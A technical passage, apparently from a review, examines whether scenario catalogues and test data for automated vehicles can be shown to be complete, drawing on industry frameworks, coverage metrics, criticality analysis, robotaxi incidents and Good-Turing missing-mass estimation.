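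A system may fail to report that it has left its domain. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Silence Is Not Assurance*, checked this for the dashboard display that shows whether a car has detected the lane markings. They analysed 39,800 seconds of driving in 13 models from three manufacturers, and compared the display with the confidence of a separate vision system and with the driver's steering. They estimate that the display reported only 47% of the seconds in which the markings were hard to perceive, so a tester who relied on it to find the edge of the domain would miss about half of them. This estimate assumes that the three signals err independently, and the display may not show everything the car's software detects.

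All of these methods need data in which the relevant factor varies, so they would miss the yellow coat if nobody in the recordings wore one. *HiBug2* (2025) partly addresses this with software that automatically generates attributes for each task and predicts groups of errors that have not yet appeared in the data. Such software could list coat colour before any tester thought of it, but it might also fail to generate that attribute.

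## Scenario catalogues argued to be complete, and how the claim is tested

Searching data for a network's weaknesses reveals a missing factor only if the factor varies in the data and somebody can identify it. Engineers can also derive a catalogue of scenarios from general facts about driving, then look for real situations that do not fit it. If a thorough search finds none, that is some evidence that the catalogue is complete, but how much depends on what would have counted as a misfit.

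### Deriving scenarios from physics

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), now in its fourth version, is an industrial-scale catalogue of this kind. The association rejects two alternatives. The first is to drive until the statistics are good enough, which by some estimates takes about 11 billion miles. Even then, the association notes, an unobserved factor could cause an accident after release. The second is to sort recorded traffic into scenarios, but the result depends on the amount of data, and recordings often show where vehicles went without showing why a sensor failed.

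The association accepts that the combinations of natural phenomena and traffic are effectively infinite. It therefore classifies the ways the environment can interfere with driving, which it divides into three processes, rather than the environment itself.

| Process | What goes wrong | Where the list of disturbances comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A sensor misses an object or reports one that is not there | The physics of each sensor (visible light for cameras, radio waves for radar, infrared light for lidar) |
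| Decision | Another road user gets in the way | The layout of the road and the positions and movements of road users |
| Operation | The vehicle cannot hold its course | The forces on its body and tyres |

The method separates rain, for example, into its effects on a vehicle, which are weaker sensor signals and reduced tyre grip. If the same physical model describes how several factors disturb a sensor, testers may choose any one of them to represent the rest, provided its range covers the ODD. If the association has listed every channel through which the world can act on a vehicle, its catalogue can be complete even though the world is infinite.

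This reasoning is strongest for vehicle control. Anything that pushes a vehicle off course acts through forces on its body or tyres, so the association can compare the grip a manoeuvre needs with the grip available. It treats the vehicle as controllable if the manoeuvre needs no more than 75% of the available grip. Oil, ice and wet leaves all reduce the available grip, so the catalogue doesn't have to list them separately.

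For traffic, the association combines four road layouts with the vehicle's own behaviour and the direction and behaviour of another vehicle. It regards the resulting 58 combinations as comprehensive for encounters between two vehicles. Some of the boundaries are choices that physics does not require. The association assumes that automated vehicles will not make ordinary U-turns, and notes that it may still have to consider car parks and tram tracks. The third version of its catalogue extended the traffic scenarios from motorways to ordinary roads, and the fourth added pedestrians.

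The argument is weakest for perception. Optics can describe how light from a yellow coat reaches the shuttle's camera, and in daylight the camera should register the coat at least as well as a dark blue one. The failure happens later, in a network trained on too few images of people in yellow, and optics can't predict which images are missing from a training set. The association does require tests of the whole system, including the software that processes the sensor data, so a test with a yellow coat would expose the problem, but the physics of the camera gives testers no particular reason to run that test.

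### What counts as foreseeable

The catalogue only has to cover part of what can happen on a road. The association starts from a United Nations principle that automated vehicles must not cause injury or death in accidents that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". It treats foreseeability and preventability as independent, which gives four quadrants.

| | Preventable | Unpreventable |
|---|---|---|
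| Foreseeable | A: the system must avoid the accident | B: the system should limit the harm |
| Unforeseeable | C: engineers collect such events and learn from them | D: society relies on insurance and other safety nets |

The safety evaluation covers only quadrant A, and the association expects manufacturers to deal with the others on a best-effort basis. In traffic scenarios, an accident is preventable if a competent and careful human driver could have avoided it. An event is foreseeable if people can normally anticipate it from past cases, the circumstances or expert knowledge. For numerical ranges, such as how abruptly another car cuts in, the association uses recorded traffic to estimate how often each combination of values occurs. It then includes the combinations whose probability exceeds a threshold based partly on what society will accept.

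The pedestrian in the yellow coat is hard to place in this table. A careful driver would stop for her, so the accident is preventable, but whether it is foreseeable depends on how we describe it. Everybody can foresee that people will wear yellow, which puts her in quadrant A and means the catalogue should have included her. But before somebody discovered the gap in the network, hardly anyone could have foreseen that wearing yellow would matter. That puts her in quadrant C, where her absence from the catalogue is not an error. Once engineers know about the problem, she moves to quadrant A and they can add her.

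If the second reading is allowed, a catalogue is complete when it contains whatever people could reasonably have thought of so far, so it can be complete at every moment and still keep missing things. That may be a fair standard for deciding whether a manufacturer was negligent, but it is weaker than relevance completeness, which depends on what makes the shuttle fail, whether or not anyone could have anticipated it. Whether the risk in the excluded quadrants is acceptable is a separate question that depends on how large that risk is.

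### Matching the catalogue to accident records

The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association also checks its traffic scenarios against accident records from several countries.

| Records | Share that fits the catalogue | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| German motorway accidents | 6,787 of 7,567 (about 90%) | 49 accidents involving German road features, and 731 others |
| US categories of events before a crash, motorways only | 6 of 16 categories | Mostly illegal behaviour or unpreventable events |
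| Japanese accidents between vehicles, 2018–2019 | 99.89% of about a million accident scenes | Scenes without enough detail |
| Japanese accidents with cyclists | 99.85% of about 129,500 accident scenes | Scenes without enough detail |

The German comparison is the most informative because it revealed a gap. The association had taken its road layouts from Japanese design rules, and 49 accidents happened on roads with features that those rules do not describe. Engineers can add the missing features, as the association recommends.

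The other 731 accidents fall into 37 types, 28 of which involve illegal behaviour, such as driving the wrong way or parking on the hard shoulder. Most of the rest involve obstacles, animals or other hard-to-predict events. The association thinks that conventional automated systems could not easily prevent many of these accidents, and it suggests that law enforcement and better traffic rules could help. But it also requires foreseeable scenarios to include typical violations by other road users, and animals on motorways are fairly foreseeable too. If these accidents count as omissions, the catalogue misses about a tenth of the German accidents and most of the American categories.

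A misfit was much less likely in the Japanese comparison, whose figures look much better. The association compared the records with its catalogue by classing each vehicle's action as "going straight", "lane change or swerving" or "turning". Setting off, stopping suddenly, standing still and parking all counted as going straight. The other vehicle could come from the same direction, a crossing direction or the opposite one. It is hard to imagine a collision between two vehicles on a road that fits none of these categories. The 0.11% that did not count as covered were scenes in which the record gave an action only as "other". The 99.89% figure therefore shows mainly that most records were detailed enough to sort.

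For pedestrians, the association compared accident patterns instead of individual cases. Two Japanese patterns had no match, and both involved reversing vehicles. All these accidents had happened away from public roads, for example in car parks, so the association concluded that the catalogue contains every pedestrian scenario needed for public roads. The two patterns would be harder to dismiss for a shuttle that runs on a university campus.

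These comparisons all use someone else's classification as a baseline. For Germany, the association states as a prerequisite that the accident database adequately represents all reasonably foreseeable scenarios, so the comparison cannot test that assumption. The records also mostly describe accidents that human drivers had. People see a yellow coat very well, so one would rarely be recorded as a cause. The comparisons cover only traffic scenarios, so they could not have revealed a missing factor in perception.

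### Trying to refute the catalogue

Glasmacher, Weber and Eckstein (2024), in *Towards a Completeness Argumentation for Scenario Concepts*, test a claim of completeness by trying to refute it. They call a set of scenario categories sufficiently complete for a given use if it adequately captures all relevant driving situations. They arrange the argument as a tree in which the completeness claim rests on narrower claims, and these rest on evidence. At each step they state a counter-hypothesis, for example that some basic constellation of road users is missing from the set. If the evidence supports the counter-hypothesis, the set is incomplete or the reasoning at that step is inadequate. If the evidence refutes it, they count the step as confirmed. Nobody can inspect every situation that could occur, however, so in practice the strength of the confirmation depends on how thorough the search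 was.

They mainly searched for "base scenarios", elementary relations between the vehicle and one other road user, such as following a car. They wrote a rule for detecting each type and applied the rules to the inD dataset, which contains 13,499 trajectories from drone recordings of four urban intersections. Any second of the recordings that fit no base scenario would have shown that the catalogue was incomplete. The rules found 59,253 base scenarios, and every second belonged to at least one of them.

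Glasmacher and colleagues make this result more meaningful by requiring positively worded rules. If the catalogue divided objects into vehicles and non-vehicles, anything unknown would fall into one of the two groups. The delivery robot would count as a non-vehicle, and nobody would notice that the catalogue had no specific category for it. With one positive rule for pedestrians and another for cars, the robot could fit neither, and the testers would learn about the gap.

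A positive rule can still be too broad. If the shuttle's testers defined a scenario as "another road user is within 50 metres", they could assign nearly every second of a busy afternoon to it without learning what the road users were doing. Assigning every second is therefore stronger evidence that the catalogue is complete when the classes are finer. A second also counts as assigned if one car in it is recognised, even if another road user in it belongs to no scenario.

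Glasmacher and colleagues therefore also ask whether a scenario's parameters are sufficient to reconstruct what happened. An earlier evaluation had found small deviations between recorded and reconstructed trajectories. Whether such deviations are acceptable depends on whether they change the vehicle's behaviour, and relevance completeness depends on this too. The researchers could not tell whether they did, because they had assumed a generic vehicle and would have needed simulations of a real one.

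They also assumed that only the movements of other road users affect the vehicle's behaviour, and they left perception out. A yellow coat is then irrelevant by definition. Such a restriction can be justified, as in their example of leaving out colour for a radar. But the shuttle has a camera, so in its case the result supports at most the part of the catalogue that describes how people and vehicles move.

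Glasmacher and colleagues describe the recordings as far from complete for any reasonable ODD, and they expect to revise the set when new kinds of road user or road layout appear. They also acknowledge that they can't find unforeseen scenarios by argument alone and need outside data to do so.

### How a broad class produces full coverage

A study of motorway traffic shows how much a coverage figure depends on the choice of classes. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024) used drone recordings from six places on German motorways. They treated each of 109,986 vehicles in turn as the vehicle under test and extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, such as another car cutting in. They also attached 18 tags, such as "truck" or "changing lane to the right".

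One of their measures asks whether every tag occurs often enough in every category:

Coverage(n) = [1 / (n × |L| × |C|)] × Σ min(n, N(L, C))

Here |L| is the number of tags, |C| the number of categories, and N(L, C) the number of scenarios in category C that have tag L. The sum runs over all 18 × 10 = 180 pairs. The tester chooses n, the number of examples wanted for each pair, and the minimum prevents a surplus in one pair from making up for a shortage in another. For the same recordings, coverage is 100% with n = 10, because even the rarest pair has 12 scenarios, but falls below 100% with n = 100, because that pair contributes only 12 of the 100 examples wanted.

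Another measure is the share of recorded time that falls into at least one category, which was about 75%. In the remaining quarter, no other vehicle was doing anything that the ten categories describe, or there was no other vehicle at all. De Gelder and colleagues point out that they could reach 100% by adding the category "ego vehicle has no leading vehicle", where the ego vehicle is the one under test. That category would include a lane with a loose tyre ahead as well as an empty lane. Glasmacher and colleagues try to avoid this kind of negative definition.

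They note that two categories, "driving on motorway" and "driving on a non-motorway road", would also cover every moment but might miss important information.

Counting the vehicles that scenarios cover is a more demanding test than counting the seconds they cover. De Gelder and colleagues measured the share of vehicles near the test vehicle that played a main part in some scenario. The share was 100% for vehicles ahead in the same lane, but only within 10 metres. It dropped substantially when they included neighbouring lanes, and vehicles two lanes away had no main part in any category, which a count of covered seconds would not have shown.

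They leave measuring completeness to future research. They warn that coverage can be high even when the recordings lack important information. Their own data contain only the trajectories of cars and trucks, so even full coverage of those data could not show whether glare blocked a driver's view or a network misread a sign.

### Waiting for unexplained conflicts to become rare

Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues also treat driving as an "infinite-dimensional domain". In *Criticality Analysis for the Verification and Validation of Automated Vehicles*, they propose to map this domain onto a finite set of factors that explain how dangerous situations arise. They call each factor a criticality phenomenon, which they define as a single influence or a combination of influences associated with a higher risk to the people involved.

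The analysts take a candidate phenomenon, such as occlusion, where something blocks the view of a road user, and define it in an ontology. They then check whether it is associated with increased danger in the data. If it is, they build a causal model of how it creates danger, test the model, and move on to the next candidate. The analysis has converged when the listed phenomena explain everything in the data. *Criticality Analysis as part of the VVMethods Safety Argumentation* (Neurohr, 2021) reports that occlusion was associated with 2,701 of 12,394 accidents, or about 22%, in a German database of urban accidents involving a passenger car.

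This test assumes that the relevant phenomena are few enough to manage and that each leaves traces in a growing body of data. According to Westhofen and colleagues, if both assumptions are true, a missing phenomenon will eventually cause a traffic conflict that none of the listed ones explains. Analysts then add the missing phenomenon, and unexplained conflicts become rarer as the list approaches completeness. This is a better design than matching a catalogue to a fixed set of accident types, because new data can always show that the list is incomplete.

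But a conflict can also count as explained too easily. *Advances on the Criticality Analysis for Automated Driving Systems* (Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) reports a search of the accident database for 116 phenomena. Of the roughly 13,000 accidents in its distribution, only 94 involved none of the phenomena, and the most common number per accident was five. The list explains less about urban accidents than these figures suggest, because it includes entries as broad as "intersection" and "speed". Another entry, road users whose planned paths intersect, applies to 55% of the accidents. Two cars that collide at a crossroads will nearly always satisfy it, whatever else went wrong.

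The causal step is supposed to separate real explanations from factors that are merely present, but according to Neurohr and colleagues, researchers have carried it out for only a few phenomena. The evidence so far shows that accidents usually involve something on the list, but an unlisted factor could still have determined the outcome.

One entry that bears directly on the shuttle is "dark clothing" of pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, which ranks fourteenth among the phenomena by estimated risk, at 126 accidents per billion kilometres driven. The estimate reflects the tendency of human drivers to overlook people in dark clothes at night, whereas the shuttle has the opposite weakness. A tester who followed the list literally would dress the simulated pedestrians in black or dark blue, and the network would probably pass. A tester who took the entry more generally, as a sign that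 clothing can matter, would add the missing dimension and discover the weakness.

Neurohr and colleagues recognise that accident records omit situations that people handle without trouble but a machine might not, so they treat phenomena that arise from sensors and software as a separate group. Those caused by a particular product, they write, "can only be characterized for a specific implementation", and analysts have to find them by generalising from failures they have observed. The project began with 166 candidates relevant to human traffic, and by March 2022 its database held 299 phenomena. Because the project had meanwhile widened its scope to sensors, the growth doesn't refute the assumption that the number is manageable, but it does suggest that the size of a finished list depends heavily on what kind of driver the analysts have in mind.

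The assumption about traces may also fail. As with the catch-all class, a collision with the woman in the yellow coat could be recorded under an existing entry, "pedestrian on road", without changing the rate of unexplained conflicts. Analysts would notice the gap only by comparing the collision with other encounters at the same speed, distance and friction in which the shuttle stopped. Neurohr suggests in his slides, as a point for discussion, that unusual cases arise as combinations of listed phenomena, but the coat is not such a combination.

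Neurohr and colleagues do not claim that a complete catalogue is possible, only that the search can become saturated, meaning that more data and knowledge no longer turn up strong associations that the list fails to explain. They concede that nobody can formally prove the two assumptions, although they think it quite likely that both hold in some form. Saturation is relative to the information collected so far, and analysts have to keep checking as vehicles and regulations change. A levelling curve also does not show how much is still missing, which requires a statistical estimate of the types that nobody has seen.

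### Robotaxi failures and a list that makes no claim to completeness

Koopman and Frank Fratrik took a more modest approach in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events?* (2019). They compiled a long list of things that developers of self-driving cars should consider, but thought it was probably incomplete. Besides weather and road surfaces, the list covers traffic laws, traffic lights and other signals, local customs for negotiating with other drivers, and the reliability of communication links. A real failure caused by something outside the list would show that it is incomplete.

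The school bus failures of Waymo's robotaxis do not show that the list of scenarios is incomplete. In most circumstances, American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported 19 cases in which a Waymo vehicle had illegally passed one of its buses. In December, Waymo recalled the software of about 3,000 vehicles over the problem. This well-known traffic law and the bus's signals both fall under headings on the list, and the vehicles mishandled a situation that their developers knew about.

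The same is true of a January 2026 collision in Santa Monica, California, in which a Waymo vehicle hit a child who had run into the road from behind a parked car near a school. Occlusion is one of the most familiar dangers in traffic, and the criticality analysts used it as their first example.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 is harder to classify. Traffic lights went dark across part of the city, and Waymo vehicles came to a halt at junctions. Waymo said its vehicles treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation, and that the power cut caused a surge in these requests. The list includes both signals and communication links, but a scenario that describes one vehicle at one junction has no dimension for how many other vehicles are requesting confirmation at the same time. A team that tested dark signals one vehicle at a time could have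 achieved full coverage without encountering the problem.

A failure on a listed factor is therefore not evidence that the catalogue is missing a dimension, though it does not rule one out. If a vehicle stops for one school bus but passes another showing the same signals, something else made the difference, such as the angle of the bus or the surrounding traffic.

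## Heavy-tailed events and the probability of what has not been seen

When a company learns that its vehicles pass stopped school buses, it can change the software and test the change. How much safer the vehicles become depends on how many other kinds of failure remain and how often each one happens. Engineers can expect to find and fix nearly all of them if there are a few dozen, but if there are a hundred thousand very rare ones, years of fixing may make hardly any difference.

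### A billion miles of testing

Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, illustrates this with two imaginary vehicles. Each meets an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles on average, so each meets about 1,000 in a billion miles of testing. One vehicle has 100 equally common types of surprise, and the other has 100,000.

| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between occurrences of any one type | 100 million | 100 billion |
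| Average occurrences of each type during testing | 10 | 0.01 |
| Types that occur at least once | Almost certainly all | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises once engineers have fixed every type they saw | With luck, no surprises remain | 1.01 million |

The last two rows follow from a calculation. If a type occurs λ times on average during the tests, and occurrences are independent, the chance that it never occurs is e^(−λ). With 100 types, λ is 10, and each type has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of never occurring in the tests. With 100,000 types, λ is 0.01, and the testers can expect to see about 995 of them. Fixing all 995 leaves 99,005 types. Each occurs once per 100 billion miles, so the vehicle still meets one of them every 1.01 million miles on average.

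The vehicle with 100,000 types has what Koopman calls a heavy-tailed distribution of surprises. A distribution is heavy-tailed here if many individually rare types of event together have substantial probability. Koopman's 2018 slides suggest, with a question mark, that the real world is like this. In his 2026 article, he expects edge cases on open roads to follow such a distribution, and he compares severe crashes to lottery jackpots. A record of a million tickets will probably not include a grand prize, although the grand prize is the main reason people play.

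His arithmetic assumes that each fix removes exactly one type, but a real fix can remove more. If engineers retrain a network on people in yellow coats, it may also start to recognise people in yellow ponchos, who never appeared in testing. Koopman accepts in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, his summary of a position paper, that generalising from observed events to whole classes of unusual situations will help. But it has to help a lot. Even if each of the 995 fixes removed ten types, the vehicle would still encounter a surprise every 1.11 million miles.

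Koopman, Kane and Black (2019) warn in *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* that a repair can introduce a new fault, so testers who rely on road mileage alone would have to restart their count after every repair. Retraining may also fail. Koopman cites a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its vehicles to stop for school buses.

### Counting the types that turned up once

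Nobody who tests a real vehicle knows whether it could encounter 100 types of surprise or 100,000, but the test records would look very different in the two cases. With 100 types, the testers would see each one about ten times, whereas with 100,000, nearly every surprise would be of a new type that they would hardly ever see again. Statisticians can quantify this difference.

The missing mass is the total probability of all the types that a sample does not contain. If p(x) is the probability of type x, the missing mass after n observations is:

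Mₙ = Σ p(x), summed over every type x that is absent from the sample

In Koopman's example an observation is one surprise, so the missing mass is the chance that the next surprise will be of a new type. The testers cannot calculate it directly because they do not know p(x). The usual estimate is the Good-Turing estimator, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953:

Gₙ = (number of types seen exactly once) / n

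*Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator* (Hsu, 2025) explains why the Good-Turing estimate, Gₙ, works. A surprise would have been new to testers who had seen all the others if its type appears only once in the record, and not otherwise. Gₙ is the share of surprises that would have been new in this sense. Its average equals the average missing mass of a sample with one fewer observation, whatever the distribution.

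With 100,000 types, the testers' 1,000 surprises would include about 990 types seen once and about five seen twice. The estimate is 990/1,000, or 99%, which matches the true probability that the next surprise will be of an unseen type. With 100 types, almost certainly none would be seen only once, so the estimate would be zero, while the true figure averages about 0.004%. The testers don't need to know how many types exist in either case. They can also predict the effect of fixing every type they have seen before they fix any. A missing mass of 99% means that unseen types alone cause 0.99 surprises per million miles, which is Koopman's one surprise per 1.01 million.

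Unseen types can exist even when the estimate is zero. Suppose the vehicle with 100 types also had a large pool of extremely rare ones, which together made up 0.3% of its surprises. About one test campaign in 20 would encounter nothing from that pool, and its record would look as complete as if the pool did not exist. The missing mass also does not measure harm. If the types in the pool are unusually deadly, 0.3% of the surprises could cause a large share of the deaths.

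### No estimator works for every distribution

Mossel and Ohannessian (2015), in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, proved that no estimator of the missing mass has a relative error that becomes small for every distribution as the sample grows. Here, "becomes small" means that for any tolerance ε, the probability that the ratio of the estimate to the true missing mass lies within ε of 1 approaches 1.

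Relative error is a strict standard. If the true missing mass is one in a million and the estimate is one in a thousand, the absolute error is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate is a thousand times too high. The Good-Turing estimator's absolute error shrinks for every distribution as the sample grows. That is enough to tell 99% from almost nothing, as in Koopman's example, but perhaps not for a company whose safety target depends on very small probabilities.

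The proof uses pairs of worlds that can produce the same data. In the simplest pair, the types have these probabilities:

| Type | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 3 | 3/16 | 1/16 |
| All others together | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Suppose 13 observations contain only types 1 and 2, which is unlikely but possible in both worlds. The missing mass is 3/16 + 1/4 = 7/16 in World A and 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 in World B. An estimator depends only on the observations, so it gives the same number in both worlds and must be off by at least 1/16 in at least one of them.

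A larger sample would soon include type 3 and remove this ambiguity, so Mossel and Ohannessian recreate it among rarer types. They begin with a distribution in which each type is half as probable as the one before. They then split every type after the first into two, one three times as probable as the other, without yet deciding which is which. Each time the sample size doubles, the next pair creates the same difficulty. To compare two worlds, they use a coupling, a way of drawing both samples together so that they agree as far as the probabilities allow. They use it to show that, at any sample size, the samples are identical and stop in the middle of the critical pair with a probability of at least 2 in 10,000. For each pair in turn, they then pick the order that makes the given estimator fail, which produces a single distribution on which that estimator keeps failing at larger and larger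 sample sizes.

This rules out a guarantee, but the failures in the proof are rare, and Mossel and Ohannessian say they made no serious effort to find the best constants. An engineer can also avoid the theorem by assuming something about the distribution, for example that its probabilities follow a known formula with one unknown parameter. But the assumption has to hold for types nobody has seen, and the sample alone cannot confirm that.

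### Why a heavy tail makes the estimate better

The distributions in the proof have light tails, which means that the probabilities of successive types fall off very quickly. A comparison of two simple distributions shows why such tails cause trouble. In one, each type is half as probable as the type before it. In the other, the probability of type j is proportional to 1/j², which is a power law and has a much heavier tail. The averages are approximately:

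| | Each type half as probable as the last | Probability proportional to 1/j² |
|---|---|---|
| Missing mass after 10,000 observations | 0.014% | 0.7% |
| Types seen once in 10,000 observations | 1.4 | 69 |
| Missing mass after 1,000,000 observations | 0.00014% | 0.07% |
| Types seen once in 1,000,000 observations | 1.4 | 690 |

The heavy tail is much worse for coverage, because a hundred times as much data reduces the unseen probability only tenfold, compared with a hundredfold for the light tail. But it is better for estimation. With the light tail, the number of types seen once averages 1.4 however much data the testers collect, so the estimate depends largely on chance. About a fifth of samples contain no such types, which gives an estimate of zero. With the heavy tail, the count grows to 69 and then 690, so chance changes it by a smaller and smaller proportion.

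*On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2018) gives a simpler proof of the impossibility theorem and shows how fast the estimate improves when the tail is heavy. If the probability of type j is proportional to j^(−1/α), with α between 0 and 1, the relative error of the Good-Turing estimator shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/2). No estimator can achieve a faster rate for every such power law. When the probabilities are proportional to 1/j², α is one half, so halving the relative error takes 16 times as much data.

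Koopman's argument and the theorem therefore create difficulties for testers in different cases. If a vehicle's surprises are heavy-tailed, testers can't expect to see most types, but they can estimate fairly accurately the total probability of the types they have missed. If the tail is light, they will have seen nearly everything, but their estimate of the small remaining probability may be badly wrong. The theorem most affects testers who need to prove that this remainder is extremely small.

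### Saturation curves and species estimators

The saturation that the criticality analysts hope for is easiest to see on a graph of the number of distinct types against the number of observations. The curve rises by one with each observation of a new type, so its average slope is the missing mass. For Koopman's vehicle with 100 types, the curve would be flat long before the end of the tests. For the vehicle with 100,000 types, the curve would still be rising by 99 for every 100 surprises.

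*Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* (Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2019) turns this idea into a rule for when to stop collecting data. It treats data collection as a coupon collector's problem, like filling an album with football stickers from packets bought at random. The method adds one hypothetical undiscovered scenario type to the known ones, gives it a probability, and simulates how many samples it would take to see every type at least once. Testers may stop once they have collected more samples than that without meeting a new type.

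For a motorway with 15 known types, a hypothetical type with a probability of 0.001 required about 3,000 samples at 95% confidence. A probability of 0.0001 required about 30,000, and 0.00001 about 333,000. With 45 known types instead of 15, the first two sample counts hardly changed. The number of samples therefore depends mainly on how rare an unseen type must be for testers to ignore it, and the data cannot determine that threshold. A vehicle that meets one scenario a minute would encounter a type with a probability of 0.001 about every 17 hours.

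Encountering every type of surprise becomes impractical when there are many rare types. Suppose Koopman's vehicle meets one surprise every million miles and there are 100 equally common types. By the standard formula for the coupon collector's problem, it would need about 520 surprises on average to encounter every type, or 520 million miles of driving. With 100,000 types, it would need about 1.2 million surprises, or 1.2 trillion miles.

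Biologists face a similar question when they use the animals they have caught to estimate how many species live in a forest. Celin (2019) applied their methods to driving in *Data completeness assessment for real-world traffic scenarios*. Twenty people drove a fixed 46-kilometre route near Amersfoort in the Netherlands, in daylight and dry weather. Celin divided the road around the car into 12 cells, reaching 15 metres ahead and behind, and defined a scenario class by which cells contained another vehicle. With at most six other vehicles, there are 2,510 possible classes. The 23,412 recorded items fell into 616 of them, and 163 of those classes appeared only once.

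This collection contains only about 25% of the possible classes, but the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is just 163/23,412, or 0.7%. If the drivers had continued along the same route in the same conditions, roughly 99% of what they met would have belonged to a class already in the data. The missing mass is small because most of the missing classes are rare, such as arrangements with six vehicles packed closely around the car.

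Three species estimators, which infer the total number of classes from the 616, gave about 1,180, 1,810 and 4,490. Celin could compare them with the 2,510 that the grid allows, but for most real lists nobody knows the true total. The number of unseen classes is much harder to estimate than their total probability, the missing mass. A million classes that each had a probability of one in a trillion would add a million to the total number of classes but only one in a million to the missing mass, and a sample of ordinary size would contain none of them.

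Celin also ran the estimators on arrangements of at most three vehicles. The drivers had met 294 of the 299 possible classes, and the estimates of the total lay between 295 and 307. Going from three vehicles to six reduced the share of classes seen from 98% to 25%, although the roads and drivers were the same. The missing mass also depends on the choice of classes. If Celin had recorded every position to the nearest centimetre, almost every item would have been unique and the estimated missing mass would have been close to 100%. With the single class "something happens", it would have been zero. A low estimate is therefore less informative when the classes are coarser, and the same was true of the full coverage in the inD study.

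The Good-Turing estimator measures how much probability lies in the unseen classes of a given classification, so it assumes relevance completeness rather than testing it.

Sorting failures by cause, as Koopman does in his example, partly solves this problem. His types are kinds of surprise, and investigators can add a new one after a failure even if the scenario ontology has no word for it. If they discover that a shuttle failed to brake because of a yellow coat, they can record "yellow clothing" as a type seen once. The count can then include failures along a dimension the ontology lacks, as long as the investigators find the cause. Koopman, Kane and Black describe correct diagnosis as "no small thing", especially if the remedy is to retrain a network.

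### Whether driving really has a heavy tail

The most direct evidence would be a long list of a vehicle's failures, sorted by cause, with the number of causes that occurred only once. Most published evidence is less direct. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how often vehicles accelerate or brake much harder than expected, using recordings of human drivers and automated vehicles from the United States, Europe and China. A neural network predicted each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 seconds ahead and the standard deviation of that prediction. The researchers then divided the prediction error by the standard deviation.

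If these errors followed the normal distribution, about six in ten million would be larger than five standard deviations. On average, the real figure was about 70,000 times what the normal distribution implied. A "shifted power law" fitted much better:

|σ| = a(δᵏ − 1)

Here δ is the probability of an error larger than |σ|, a is a positive scale, and k is a negative number that determines how heavy the tail is. In simulated traffic based on the normal distribution, human-driven vehicles had no crashes in 35.3 million miles. In simulations based on the power law, they had 3.1 crashes per million miles, compared with a real rate of about 2.

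Part of the gap may come from the network's standard deviations. By Chebyshev's inequality, no distribution can have more than 4% of its values five or more standard deviations from the mean. Yet the curve that Chen and colleagues fitted to one set of recordings, MicroSimACC (a = 75.1, k = −0.041), puts about 21% of the errors beyond that distance. The network must have predicted too little variation there, which would make the normal distribution look worse than it is. Abrupt driving is probably still more common than a normal distribution suggests, since two other heavier-tailed distributions also fitted the data better.

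This tail differs from the one in Koopman's argument. Chen and colleagues measured how extreme the values of one dimension, acceleration, become, and almost any scenario ontology already includes it. Testers who relied on the normal distribution should allow for much harder braking by other vehicles, which they can do by widening a range. The study does not show how many types of surprise there are, or whether any of them involve a property missing from the ontology.

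The case that there are many types of event rests mostly on experience. Koopman lists local events that an outsider would hardly think of, such as residents using chairs to reserve parking spaces, and students running across a busy road from a bus a few minutes before classes start. He adds that companies have spent tens of billions of dollars and realised that they can't catch every edge case. This is good evidence that the number of types is large, but it doesn't establish their combined probability, which determines whether fixing them one at a time will work.

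### When the count is misleading

The most serious errors come from the way people sort events into types. Suppose Koopman's vehicle has 100,000 types of surprise, but the investigators file all 1,000 surprises under 50 familiar headings, such as "pedestrian on road". Each heading then contains about 20 surprises, and probably none contains just one, so the estimated missing mass falls from 99% to about zero, although the vehicle has not changed.

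Software can make this mistake too. Celin's program assumed a three-lane road, so on a four-lane road it assigned vehicles in the leftmost lane to the lane next to it and put different situations in the same class. Hauer and colleagues found a similar problem in a published set of city driving data. Its creators had defined six scenario types by hand and mapped every recording to one of them, so new types could not appear however much data they added.

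The company can also count only the failures it notices. If the shuttle fails to detect a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb, nothing prompts an investigation. The company's estimate of the missing mass therefore covers only the kinds of surprise it tends to notice. Koopman argues that because "getting lucky doesn't scale," a dangerous event is a safety issue even if it causes no harm.

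Finally, the estimator assumes that observations are independent draws from a distribution that stays the same. Observations are not independent when a snowstorm affects 40 of a fleet's vehicles in one afternoon. If all 40 fail in the same way, that type of failure is counted 40 times instead of once, although there was only one storm, and the estimate of what remains unseen comes out too low. The distribution also changes over the year. Koopman, Kane and Black mention unusual-looking pedestrians at Halloween and clocks changing for daylight saving time. A test campaign that ran from January to September would miss Halloween however many miles it covered.

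The second part fails whenever the vehicle or its surroundings change. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a safety mailing list, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update and the continual changes in the operating environment potentially invalidate earlier experience. Retraining the shuttle's network might fix the problem with yellow coats and create one with green umbrellas. The old record would not show the umbrella problem, because umbrellas caused no failures at the time. If people on campus began wearing reflective sashes, the effect would be the same without any change to the software. A company that updates its software every week may never collect enough data on one version to estimate a small missing mass.

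### A tail made of combinations

Even if the count of 990 types seen once is correct, it does not show that the scenario ontology lacks a dimension, because each surprise could be a different rare combination of values the ontology already lists. Five dimensions with ten values each have 10⁵ = 100,000 combinations, so Koopman's vehicle could have 100,000 types of surprise even if its ontology included everything that matters.

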